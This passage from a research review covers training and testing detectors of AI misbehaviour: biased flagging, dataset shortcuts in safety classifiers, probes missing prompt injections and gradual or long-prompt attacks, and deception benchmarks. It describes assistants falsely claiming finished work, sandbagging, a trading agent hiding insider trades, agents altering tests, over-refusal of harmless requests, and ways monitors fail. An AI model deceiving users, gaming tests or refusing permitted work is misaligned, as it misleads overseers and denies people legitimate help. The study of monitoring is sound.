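If the team somehow knew both flagging rates, it could correct for them. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) reason that a flagged case with flagging rate $e$ stands for $1/e$ violations, of which $1/e - 1$ went unflagged. Each flagged blunt case stands for 1.11 violations and each flagged subtle case for 10, which gives the correct totals of 60 and 40. In training, a flagged subtle case counts as ten violations and *minus* nine harmless cases, to cancel the nine unflagged violations that the team labelled harmless. The same weights correct the recall estimate from 93% to 60%.

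The correction relies heavily on four subtle cases. By chance, reviewers could easily have flagged two or six, and the team would then have estimated 20 or 60 subtle violations. The team would also get 20 if it thought reviewers flagged 20% of subtle cases.

The team usually doesn't know the flagging rates and, as with other noisy labels, can't estimate them without a further assumption. Bekker and colleagues suggest assuming that the rate depends on only a few known attributes. The team could separate replies about software tests from replies about document reviews, assume the rate is constant within each group, and estimate it separately for each. This works in the simplified example because the average score on flagged cases is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other.

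This method works only if the detector can identify some violations in each group with certainty. Suppose the 40 false claims about document reviews look exactly like 360 honest replies about document reviews. Only four of these 400 replies are flagged, so the detector gives each one a score of 0.01. The method then takes 1% as the flagging rate and concludes that all 400 replies are violations. The team must also choose the right attributes, and its data may not include the important one. For example, the flagging rate may depend on whether the user had time to check the work, which a transcript doesn't record.

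Another assumption is that people flag clear violations more often than doubtful ones. Bekker and Davis show that a detector trained on such flags still ranks cases in the right order, so lowering its threshold can recover the ones people overlooked. The assumption is plausible when people overlook cases because it is unclear whether they are violations. But users overlook false claims about document reviews because checking them is laborious, not because the label is unclear.

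*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which lists of malicious internet traffic contain mostly well-known types. Its method also uses the annotators' confidence that each labelled case is positive. Since the probability of a flag is $e(x)\,p(x)$, dividing this confidence by the predicted probability of a flag gives $1/e(x)$, the weight needed for the correction. The confidence scores can all be too high or too low as long as they rank the cases correctly. The ranking could be wrong if reviewers who seldom notice subtle violations are also hesitant about the few they do flag.

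These weights also can't help with a kind of violation that nobody ever flags, because there are no examples to weight. Kumagai and colleagues therefore have to assume that every kind has some chance of being flagged.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, show that a developer can sometimes train a detector for new violations without labelled examples of them. Their methods need unlabelled cases from both the old and new traffic, and assume that harmless cases look the same in both. One method first learns what harmless cases look like, then uses this to find violations in the new traffic. This would suit a team whose old flags were complete but whose users had started asking for different work. It would suit the team in the example less well, because its old traffic already contains 36 unflagged subtle violations that could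 pass for harmless.

### Retraining on the detector's own flags

Once a detector is running, teams often replace human flags with the detector's own. Suppose each later month also brings 60 blunt and 40 subtle violations. The detector flags the 60 blunt ones. The team adds these to the seed set, adds everything else, including the 40 subtle violations, to the harmless examples, and retrains.

| Data so far | Flagged blunt cases | Flagged subtle cases | New score for a subtle case | Recall on flagged cases | Real recall |
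|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 (reviewers' flags) | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 0.10 | 93% | 60% |
| Months 1–2 | 114 of 120 | 4 of 80 | 0.05 | 97% | 60% |
| Months 1–3 | 174 of 180 | 4 of 120 | 0.03 | 98% | 60% |

The measured recall rises every month while the real recall stays the same. The detector also gives the subtle cases lower and lower scores, so lowering the threshold becomes a less practical way to catch them. People who check the detector's flags can remove its false positives, but they don't see the cases it missed.

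Some methods for positive-unlabelled learning have a similar weakness. Bekker and Davis describe *two-step* methods, which begin by choosing "reliable" negatives, the unlabelled cases that look least like the labelled positives. In one common version, the developer trains a classifier on the labelled positives and these negatives, adds the cases it classifies as negative to the negative set, and repeats. If subtle violations look very different from blunt ones, they may be among the first cases that the method treats as reliably harmless. These methods assume that all positives resemble the labelled ones, which is doubtful when only the obvious cases were flagged.

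### How many examples of each kind a probe needs

A seed set of mostly blunt cases does less harm if a detector trained on blunt cases also recognises subtle ones. Checkervarty, an independent researcher, measured how often activation probes transfer in this way. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each of these three concepts had four to six test sets, 14 in total, and each set represented a different kind of case. For instruction-following, the failures included refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, and answering an earlier question again.

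Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random selections at each size, and measured the probes' AUROC on the test sets. The main results are for probes that read the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google.

To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty calculated each probe's *half-gain size*, the number of examples it took to reach half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 examples for high-stakes and harm probes, compared with 164 for instruction-following probes. Half-gain size varied little overall with which language model wrote the examples, though it varied more among instruction-following probes.

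Checkervarty then trained probes on a single kind of case, on all the kinds mixed together, and on all except the kind being tested. In each table cell, the first figure is for conversations that a language model wrote, and the second is for examples from the same sources as the test sets.

| | High stakes | Harm | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, examples of the tested kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
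| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of the improvement left without the tested kind | 95% / 95% | 90% / 76% | 67% / 51% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

A probe needs roughly the same small number of examples to learn any one kind of case, but concepts differ in how well training on one kind carries over to the others. Almost any high-stakes examples are enough to train a probe for high-stakes cases in general, whereas a probe trained on genuine examples of unjustified refusal performed close to chance on every other kind of instruction failure.

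Checkervarty offers a rough rule for planning a training set. If $K$ is the number of kinds and $T$ is the AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others, a mixed set needs about

$$1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind. With perfect transfer ($T = 1$) the factor is 1, and with none ($T = 0.5$) it is $K$. For instruction-following in the examples from the test sources, the rule gives 5.1, and the measured factor was 4.7. It was right to within a factor of two on 12 of the 14 test sets with these examples, but on only 8 of 13 with machine-written ones.

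A team can apply this rule only to kinds it has thought of. Listing the kinds produced better probes in Checkervarty's results. When the language models received only a definition of instruction-following and one example, probes trained on 590 of their conversations averaged an AUROC of 0.71. When the models also received a description of each kind, probes matched that score with 80 conversations and reached 0.84 with 590.

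The worked example's four subtle cases are fewer than the half-gain size for any of the three concepts, while its 54 blunt ones are more than enough. If false completion claims behave like instruction failures, seven more subtle cases would probably help much more than 50 more blunt ones. They may well behave that way, since a reader can recognise many high-stakes conversations by their subject but has to compare a completion claim with the log. If the team waited for its reviewers to flag 11 subtle cases, the traffic would have to contain about 110, and the 99 they missed would go into the harmless set. Checkervarty's training labels were meant to be correct throughout, so the experiments don't show how well 11 correctly labelled examples work against 99 mislabelled ones.

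The exact numbers are uncertain. Three concepts are too few to show how common poor transfer is. The curves are noisy, and for about a third of them the plausible half-gain sizes span more than a factor of ten. The test sets are half positive and half negative, unlike real traffic, and many cases are adapted or constructed. Checkervarty also used examples from the same sources as the tests to decide when to stop training, which a team with no knowledge of its traffic could not do. The order of the three concepts is more reliable than the sizes, because it held with both sources of examples and on three smaller models.

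### Long prompts and gradual attacks

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind met a similar problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mainly on short prompts, including 1,928 short attacks, and tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. A probe that averages its score over all the tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

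The averaging probe fails because a long prompt dilutes the attack, even though the attack itself may be no subtler than one in a short prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 500-token attack contributes less than 0.1% of the average. Training the attention probe on long prompts as well reduced its misses to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. Redesigned probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage missed about 2% to 5% of attacks in long prompts, although they were trained only on short prompts.

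Redesigning the probes helped much less with attacks that reveal their purpose gradually over several messages, each of which may look innocent. The five probes with the best overall results missed 22% to 32% of these attacks. Some other designs missed very few but flagged at least 70% of harmless conversations about security. The training data contained only 41 gradual attacks, but they are probably harder to judge anyway, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to detect attacks by reading the text, missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work well across all these conditions.

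Forty-one examples is more than twice the largest median number that Checkervarty found a probe needed to get half of the possible improvement on a single kind of case. But a detector with half of the possible improvement may still miss many cases, and the short attacks outnumbered the gradual ones by 47 to 1. Kramár and colleagues did not vary the number of gradual attacks, so it is unclear how much another hundred would have helped. Checkervarty's figure of about ten examples is therefore better read as the point where a probe starts to learn a kind of case than as enough for a working detector.

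## What happens when the examples share a feature that has nothing to do with the target?

A detector can go wrong if the examples of the target share an unrelated feature, like the green ticks in the team's flagged transcripts, even when every label is correct and no kind of case is missing. Any feature that differs between the positive and negative examples helps a detector fit the labels, and nothing in the data shows that the ticks are irrelevant. Researchers call an unrelated feature that helps in this way a *shortcut*.

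### A stock phrase

Suppose a red team writes requests for help with crimes, and 90% of them contain the phrase "without getting caught", compared with 1% of the harmless requests used for contrast. A detector that only checks for this phrase will correctly classify 90% of the criminal requests and 99% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy on a balanced test from the same collection is 94.5%. Now suppose the phrase appears in 2% of real violations and 1% of real harmless requests. In 100,000 real requests that include 1,000 violations, the detector would catch 20 violations and raise about 990 false alarms.

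Learning a genuine sign of harmful intent as well may not help. Say that 80% of violations and 10% of harmless requests have this sign, both in the collection and in real use. A detector that used only the sign would score 85% on the test and find 80% of real violations. But training weighs each clue by how much more common it is among the positives. If the two clues are independent within each class, a request that has the sign but lacks the phrase has odds of being a violation of

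$$\frac{0.80}{0.10} \times \frac{0.10}{0.99} \approx 0.81,$$

or a probability of about 45%. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector lets it pass, because in the red team's collection the absence of the phrase is strong evidence that a request is harmless. A request with the phrase but not the sign gets a probability of about 95%. The detector therefore makes exactly the same decisions as one that looks only for the phrase, and still finds 2% of real violations. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would raise that to about 80%, but it would also lower accuracy on the team's own test by about a point, so the team would have no reason to try it.

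### Why small collections have so many shortcuts

Some shortcuts arise by chance. With five positive and five negative examples, a yes-or-no feature that varies like a coin toss has a 1 in 512 chance of separating them perfectly. A probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 numbers as input. If each were an independent coin toss, about eight would separate the ten examples. With ten examples of each class, the expected number falls below 0.01.

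Adding more examples does not remove the habits of whoever produced them. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, audited AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, and found many repeated phrases, including "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught". More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was less repetitive. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write so openly, which is plausible, but their audit did not compare the requests with real attacks.

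When a language model writes the examples, it can write differently for each class. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) studied the training data of WildGuard, a safety classifier. The safe prompts in the data tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands. The strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can".

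The way developers obtain examples can also create a shortcut. They often collect harmless replies to harmful requests from a well-behaved model, which refuses, and harmful replies from a model without safety training. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuard's training set, all labelled harmless. Those labels may all be right, but a reply can contain an apology and still give dangerous information. Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording in a harmful reply could lead classifiers to label it harmless, and that the classifiers trained on such data were the most affected. Two others, whose training data mixed plain refusals with safe replies that explained the harm or offered other help, were much less affected. The classifiers also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the varied replies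 were the reason.

### Holding out a whole dataset

A model that relies on a shortcut still scores well on a test from the same source as its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of detectors of malicious prompts.

The study combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. AdvBench and HarmBench supplied plain requests for harmful help. Other datasets contained *jailbreaks* (prompts worded to get round a model's refusals), attempts to extract a password, and *prompt injections* (instructions that an attacker hides in emails or other material for an AI system to read and obey). The harmless prompts came mainly from collections of everyday requests and from the emails of Enron, an energy company. Fomin merged two similar datasets for testing, which left 17. Eleven of these were entirely malicious or entirely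 harmless, so any feature that identified one of those eleven also revealed whether the prompt was malicious.

The main detector was a linear probe on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin first tested it by ordinary *cross-validation*, which shuffles all the prompts together, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The probe's AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then tested it on each dataset after training on all the others. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the chance of ranking a malicious prompt below a harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

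The gap was about the same for Gemma-3-27B (0.999 against 0.920) and about twice as large for two small Qwen models, where the score fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829. A larger model did not help much. The best probe correctly classified 83.0% of prompts from held-out datasets on Llama-3.3-70B and 82.3% on the 8B model.

Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a direct comparison for Llama-3.1-8B.

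| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy when training included this dataset | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, with harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, with harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
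| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, with harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, with harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

When Fomin left the Enron emails out of the training data, the probe flagged 17% of them as attacks. Most of the remaining emails in the training data came from two collections of prompt injections, so the probe had probably learned to associate emails with attacks. When Fomin left out one of those collections instead, the probe missed 29% of the attacks in it, perhaps partly because the training data now included 10,000 harmless Enron emails.

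Performance on a new dataset was also hard to predict. The Llama probe detected 91% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 43% of HarmBench's. It detected 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of them.

Some of the fall in AUROC may be due to Fomin pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, since a score of 0.6 from one probe need not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But the accuracies in the table don't depend on pooling, and most of them fell by a lot.

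Fomin then tried to find out what the probes relied on. A classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the information needed for a shortcut was available. To see whether the detector used it, Fomin took the 50 features with the largest weights and counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving any single dataset out of training cut its weight by more than half. By this measure, 28% of the top features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on how large a fall is required.

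Disabling Llama's 14 shortcut features hardly changed the AUROC, apparently because other features took over. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcut features cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset made the probe slightly worse on average. The share of attacks it detected rose by 21 points in one email collection but fell by 34 points in InjecAgent. This suggests that some of these directions carry information about both a prompt's source and whether it is an attack. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried came close to eliminating the gap.

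The lower scores may also have causes other than shortcuts. A held-out dataset may contain kinds of attack that the others lack. Mosscap, for instance, was the only source of password attacks. The dataset's makers may also have used a different definition of "malicious". A held-out test can't be used to separate these causes, but a developer who only wants to know how well the detector will do on unfamiliar data may not need to separate them.

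The test can also be too easy, because datasets often resemble one another. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain plain harmful requests. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. And if all the datasets share a feature that real traffic lacks, leaving them out one at a time won't reveal it. The team with ten transcripts has only one source, so it can't leave one out. It could collect a few false claims from another month or another version of the assistant and keep them for testing.

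### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A classifier that relies on a shortcut misses targets that lack the usual wording and flags other text that contains it. Tasawong and colleagues produced both errors in WildGuard and another classifier, NemoGuard. Both classifiers rejected nonsense strings of words typical of harmful prompts, such as "controversial" and "target", more often than strings of random words. When the researchers added words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful ones, NemoGuard let through 135, up from about 40, and WildGuard let through 20, up from about 5.

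Abuse-detection researchers had found these false positives years earlier. In 2019, Maarten Sap and others found that annotators of several hate-speech datasets had tended to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. Classifiers trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive as other tweets. Dialect, the irrelevant feature, was correlated with the offensive label partly because some labels were wrong. Annotators marked fewer of the tweets as offensive when the researchers told them about the dialect.

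Later work shows the same problem with words that name a group of people. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to find toxic comments in CivilComments, a large collection of online comments. BERT classified 93% of all comments correctly, but when they divided the comments by toxicity and by which of eight identities they mentioned, its accuracy in the worst group was only 59%. RoBERTa, which had more extensive general training, scored 56% in its worst group. The researchers then retrained BERT's last layer on examples in which each suspect feature was equally common among toxic and harmless comments. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 72%, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. They found the suspect features automatically, whereas earlier versions of this remedy needed people to label the groups.

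For chatbots, the equivalent error is *over-refusal*, or refusing harmless requests. XSTest, an early test for it by Paul Röttger and others, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), which still uses XSTest, the test contains 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe requests and 200 unsafe prompts.

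Good results on XSTest are no longer much evidence about over-refusal in general. Tasawong and colleagues found that 98% of the XSTest prompts WildGuard flagged were harmful, compared with only 40% of those it flagged on OR-Bench, a newer test with harder examples of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They point out that the safe prompts in XSTest have about the same mixture of words as WildGuard's safe training examples, while those in OR-Bench contain many more words typical of harmful ones.

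WildGuard must have learned something about intent as well as wording, because it caught 91.5% of the *unsafe* prompts in XSTest, even though they contain even more words typical of safe prompts than the safe ones do. When Tasawong and colleagues estimated the effect of harmful-sounding words and subtracted it from WildGuard's scores, the share of flags that were correct rose from 69% to 75%, averaged over six tests, but recall fell from 94% to 86%. Harmful-sounding words are often a sign of a harmful request, so a detector that ignores them misses more harmful requests.

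Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, showed how over-refusal can develop during training. They took a version of Llama 3 without its usual refusals and trained it to refuse harmful requests. They also had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each request, keeping as much of the original as possible. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about retrieving the documents "legally and securely".

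Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training only on refusals, it unsurprisingly refused all of them. But when the training also included ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers, the model still refused 71% of the harmless versions and 45% of looser rewordings that left out more of the original details. The closer a harmless request was to the harmful ones, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

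Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary harmless requests in the training data with just 248 that matched the harmful ones. Refusals of everyday requests fell from 57% to 21%, and refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts from nearly 100% to 59%. In exchange, the model failed to refuse 8% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 1.4%. The model trained with ordinary requests had also refused 96% of school maths problems, which have little in common with requests for help with crimes, so trigger wording was probably not the only cause of its refusals. (The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which has some of the same weaknesses as the detectors they were studying.)

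A shortcut can also be a position in the prompt, which a search of the attacks for suspicious vocabulary would not reveal. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to resist prompt injections, which usually come after the genuine request. They put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. After one form of this training, Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, up from 0.5% and 4% before it.

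### Matched pairs

The team could expose a shortcut more directly by writing pairs of cases that differ only in whether they belong to the target. For example, they could take a reply that uses ticks and falsely claims the tests passed, and pair it with the same reply accompanied by a log in which the tests did pass. A detector that relies only on ticks gives both the same score. It classifies half of the replies correctly but never both in a pair, so it scores zero if a pair counts only when both are correct.

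*The Illusion of Intent* applies this idea to probes for malicious intent, using pairs of malicious and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary. Standard probes that had looked nearly perfect on other datasets did worse on these pairs. In a small pilot study, training on pairs helped considerably.

*HaloGuard 1.0* includes matched pairs in its training data for every category of harm. Each pair contains a harmful prompt and a harmless one on the same topic, which keeps the alarming words where possible but has a legitimate purpose. This should make alarming words much less useful as a shortcut for identifying harmful prompts.

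Writing a pair that differs in only one respect is difficult, though. HaloGuard's harmless prompts use purposes from a list of nine, including history, statistics and journalism. A detector could learn to treat requests that mention historians or statistics as harmless, and a test made from the same nine purposes would not reveal the mistake. Matched pairs rule out only the features that their writers managed to keep the same. They also provide little information about kinds of violation that nobody included.

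### Editing out the suspect feature

Developers can also change a feature in an existing case and see whether the score changes. Li and colleagues inserted a word that is common in attacks, such as "override", into harmless prompts. This raised false refusals by up to 50%. As a control, they inserted unrelated technical words of similar length, which had no such effect. Without the control, the refusals might have been a reaction to any odd word.

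Ravuru and Srivastava automated the removal of features. A language model proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts and writes a short computer test for each one. Their program keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label. Another model then edits each pattern out of real examples while trying to preserve their meaning, and the program checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

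They tried this on a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical check, including negative words, which are more common in contradictions. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although it was strongly associated with contradiction. A suspicious pattern in the examples therefore does not prove that a particular detector uses it.

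An edit can change more than the suspect feature. In a check of 100 of Ravuru and Srivastava's edits, six had changed the correct label. Deleting words without replacing them is even riskier. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe that could no longer tell malicious prompts from harmless ones would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that it ranked almost every malicious prompt below almost every harmless one, so the deletions must have altered the prompts systematically. This is good evidence that the probes depended heavily on those words, but the score after deletion is a poor guide to how well they would handle naturally worded attacks.

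Editing the replies also requires knowing which feature to suspect. The team could easily delete the ticks from its nine replies and score them again, because anyone can see the ticks. Ravuru and Srivastava's program can propose less obvious features, but only ones that a simple test on the text can capture, which excludes most differences of style or topic. For those, the team would do better to try the detector on replies from a source that wasn't used to build it.

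## What if the examples are staged and not real instances of the target?

An example can have a defensible label and no telltale feature and still not be a real case of the target. An engineer staged two of the team's ten transcripts by telling the assistant to report a database migration that had not happened. Most examples used to build and test detectors of *deception* by AI models have a similar origin. Developers most want to catch a capable model that misleads them on purpose, for instance by hiding a goal during a safety test, but they have few confirmed cases, if any, so they make substitutes.

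### Ways to make a model lie

The quickest way to get an example of dishonesty is to instruct the model to be dishonest and then ask it something it knows, such as which country a famous city is in.

MASK, a benchmark for honesty, gives the model a role and a reason to lie. For example, the model might play the spokesperson of a company with a scandal to hide. Researchers also ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. If its answer in the role contradicts this belief, they count it as a lie.

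Researchers can also build the behaviour in by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made models that, for example, tailor their answers to a female user but deny knowing the user's gender. They wrote a prompt describing this behaviour, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, and used a second model to tidy them up. They then trained on the edited responses with the prompt removed, so that the resulting model lies without being instructed to.

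Finally, a person or another model can write the deceptive reply, and the researcher records the activations of the model under study as it processes the text. Researchers call such text *off-policy* and text the model wrote itself *on-policy*. According to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, people most commonly apply lie detectors to on-policy text. A detector may therefore be trained on off-policy text but applied to on-policy text.

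### Three reasons to doubt the labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that these substitutes can't show whether a deception detector works. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. The deception that matters most is *strategic*, so the label depends on what the model believes and is trying to do. (They count a model as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour.) They describe three ways the label can be wrong.

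A model's misleading behaviour in a staged example may be a reflex, with no plan to mislead. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to answer questions wrongly whenever a certain phrase appears. The model might be hiding the right answer, but it might also have learned only to associate the phrase with those answers, or even that the phrase changes which answer is right. Its replies would be the same in each case. If the behaviour is a reflex, a detector of strategic deception should not flag it, but the test would count that as a miss.

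In a staged example, the model may be acting rather than lying. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a thriller, describing its rigid posture and pounding adrenaline before assuring the President that all was well. Under MASK's rules, this answer is dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But Gemini may have been playing a role, much like an actor who speaks a false line and expects the audience to know that it is a play.

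Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found the MASK prompts unconvincing and much less plausible than prompts from real users. Because that question hints that something is odd, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever would write each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom did for the real ones. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* supports this with a method that doesn't involve asking the model anything. Probes trained to tell test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B classified existing deception tests as test-like. But a model can register that a prompt looks artificial without treating its reply as fiction, so neither result shows what Gemini was doing when it reassured the President.

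Third, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by Kretschmar and others, uses a similar setup to make models lie about themselves. But Gemini kept to its new identity so firmly under questioning that the researchers think it had come to believe it was Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. When invited to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt, Gemini nearly always returned to its own identity. A prompt can therefore fail to produce a lie either because the model doesn't take it seriously or because the model takes it as true.

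Some people doubt that we can rely this heavily on the distinction between acting and meaning it. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that a language model can simulate almost any character, and that its usual helpful assistant may be only the most likely one. If so, there may be no "real" speaker behind the role. Safety depends on whether the model would drop the role when the stakes became real, which is hard to test without creating real stakes.

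### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think all of them are worth pursuing and that none is enough.

One response is to choose a simpler target: statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a strategic liar will often make them. But it is unclear whether a false statement counts when the model is playing a role, and researchers still have to find out what the model believes when it makes the statement. In the online discussion, a researcher who has worked on lie-detection benchmarks was more hopeful, arguing that one can measure whether a model believes many factual statements, and that it would be valuable to know when a model contradicts its own beliefs even without knowing why.

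The team with the ten transcripts has an even easier target, because it defines overclaiming by comparing the reply with the log and does not mention belief.

Another workaround takes the labels from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it replies. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is almost certainly correct. But if the model deceives the user without writing that down, this method labels the reply honest, so it can't show whether a detector would catch that kind of deception. Cooney and colleagues add that proving a model believes the opposite of what it asserts is already a form of lie detection. Test sets built on such proof contain only lies that somebody has found a way to detect.

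Researchers might instead fine-tune a known belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief, but they still have to check that the model holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of fine-tuned models from other groups and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to be hiding. One model, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time on new questions where gender was relevant. Cooney and colleagues' own models showed the intended belief in 60% of such cases when built from Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built from Qwen 3.6.

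A fourth approach is to study unstaged misbehaviour, such as a coding agent altering the tests it is supposed to pass. The agent's actions can then contradict its words, which is better evidence than its words alone. But unstaged behaviour can be harder to label because it has more possible explanations.

The last workaround is to train the detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues object that nobody has the examples needed to find out whether it does, though they do not predict that it will fail.

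### A probe trained on pretended dishonesty

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in 2025 with very simple staged examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then supply the same simple fact as its reply to both instructions, so a "deceptive" example need not contain a lie. They also withhold the last five tokens from the probe, so its input might stop at "The blue whale is the", before "largest". The probe therefore has to use whatever trace the instruction leaves in the activations.

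The probe achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on far richer cases. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B played characters with a reason to deceive somebody. In another, it acted as a trading agent that traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager. A third involved *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Little in the probe's training resembled these situations, so it generalised well. But these tests were staged too. Smith and colleagues point out that the trading agent is a character called Alpha with an elaborate persona.

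One headline result from Goldowsky-Dill and others was that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies when they set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in the role-play test. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

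### Wider sets of lies

Other researchers have applied the same method, with small changes, to more varied lies. Natarajan and colleagues used ten test sets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had models answer factual questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 honest and dishonest replies, all written by the models under study.

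| Test | Model | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original role-play, trading and sandbagging tests | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96–0.999 |
| Following an instruction to convince the user of something false | Gemma-2-9B | 0.984 |
| Sandbagging | Gemma-2-9B | 0.518 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure (part of MASK) | Gemma-2-9B | 0.374 |
| False answers in character, true answers as the usual assistant | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.862 |
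| The same answers, all placed after the character's prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.438 |
| Lies by models with a prompt to lie | Various, median | 0.91 |
| Lies by models fine-tuned to lie | Two Qwen 27B models, median | 0.75 |
| Denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 |

Gemma-2-9B is much smaller than the model in the original tests, which may explain part of the drop on sandbagging. But the same Llama model produced both the best and the worst scores in the table.

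The two rows on answers in character show how a test can make a probe look better than it is. In the first, every false reply follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the usual assistant's, so the prompt alone is enough to tell them apart. When von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of reply after the same character's prompt, the probe did slightly worse than guessing.

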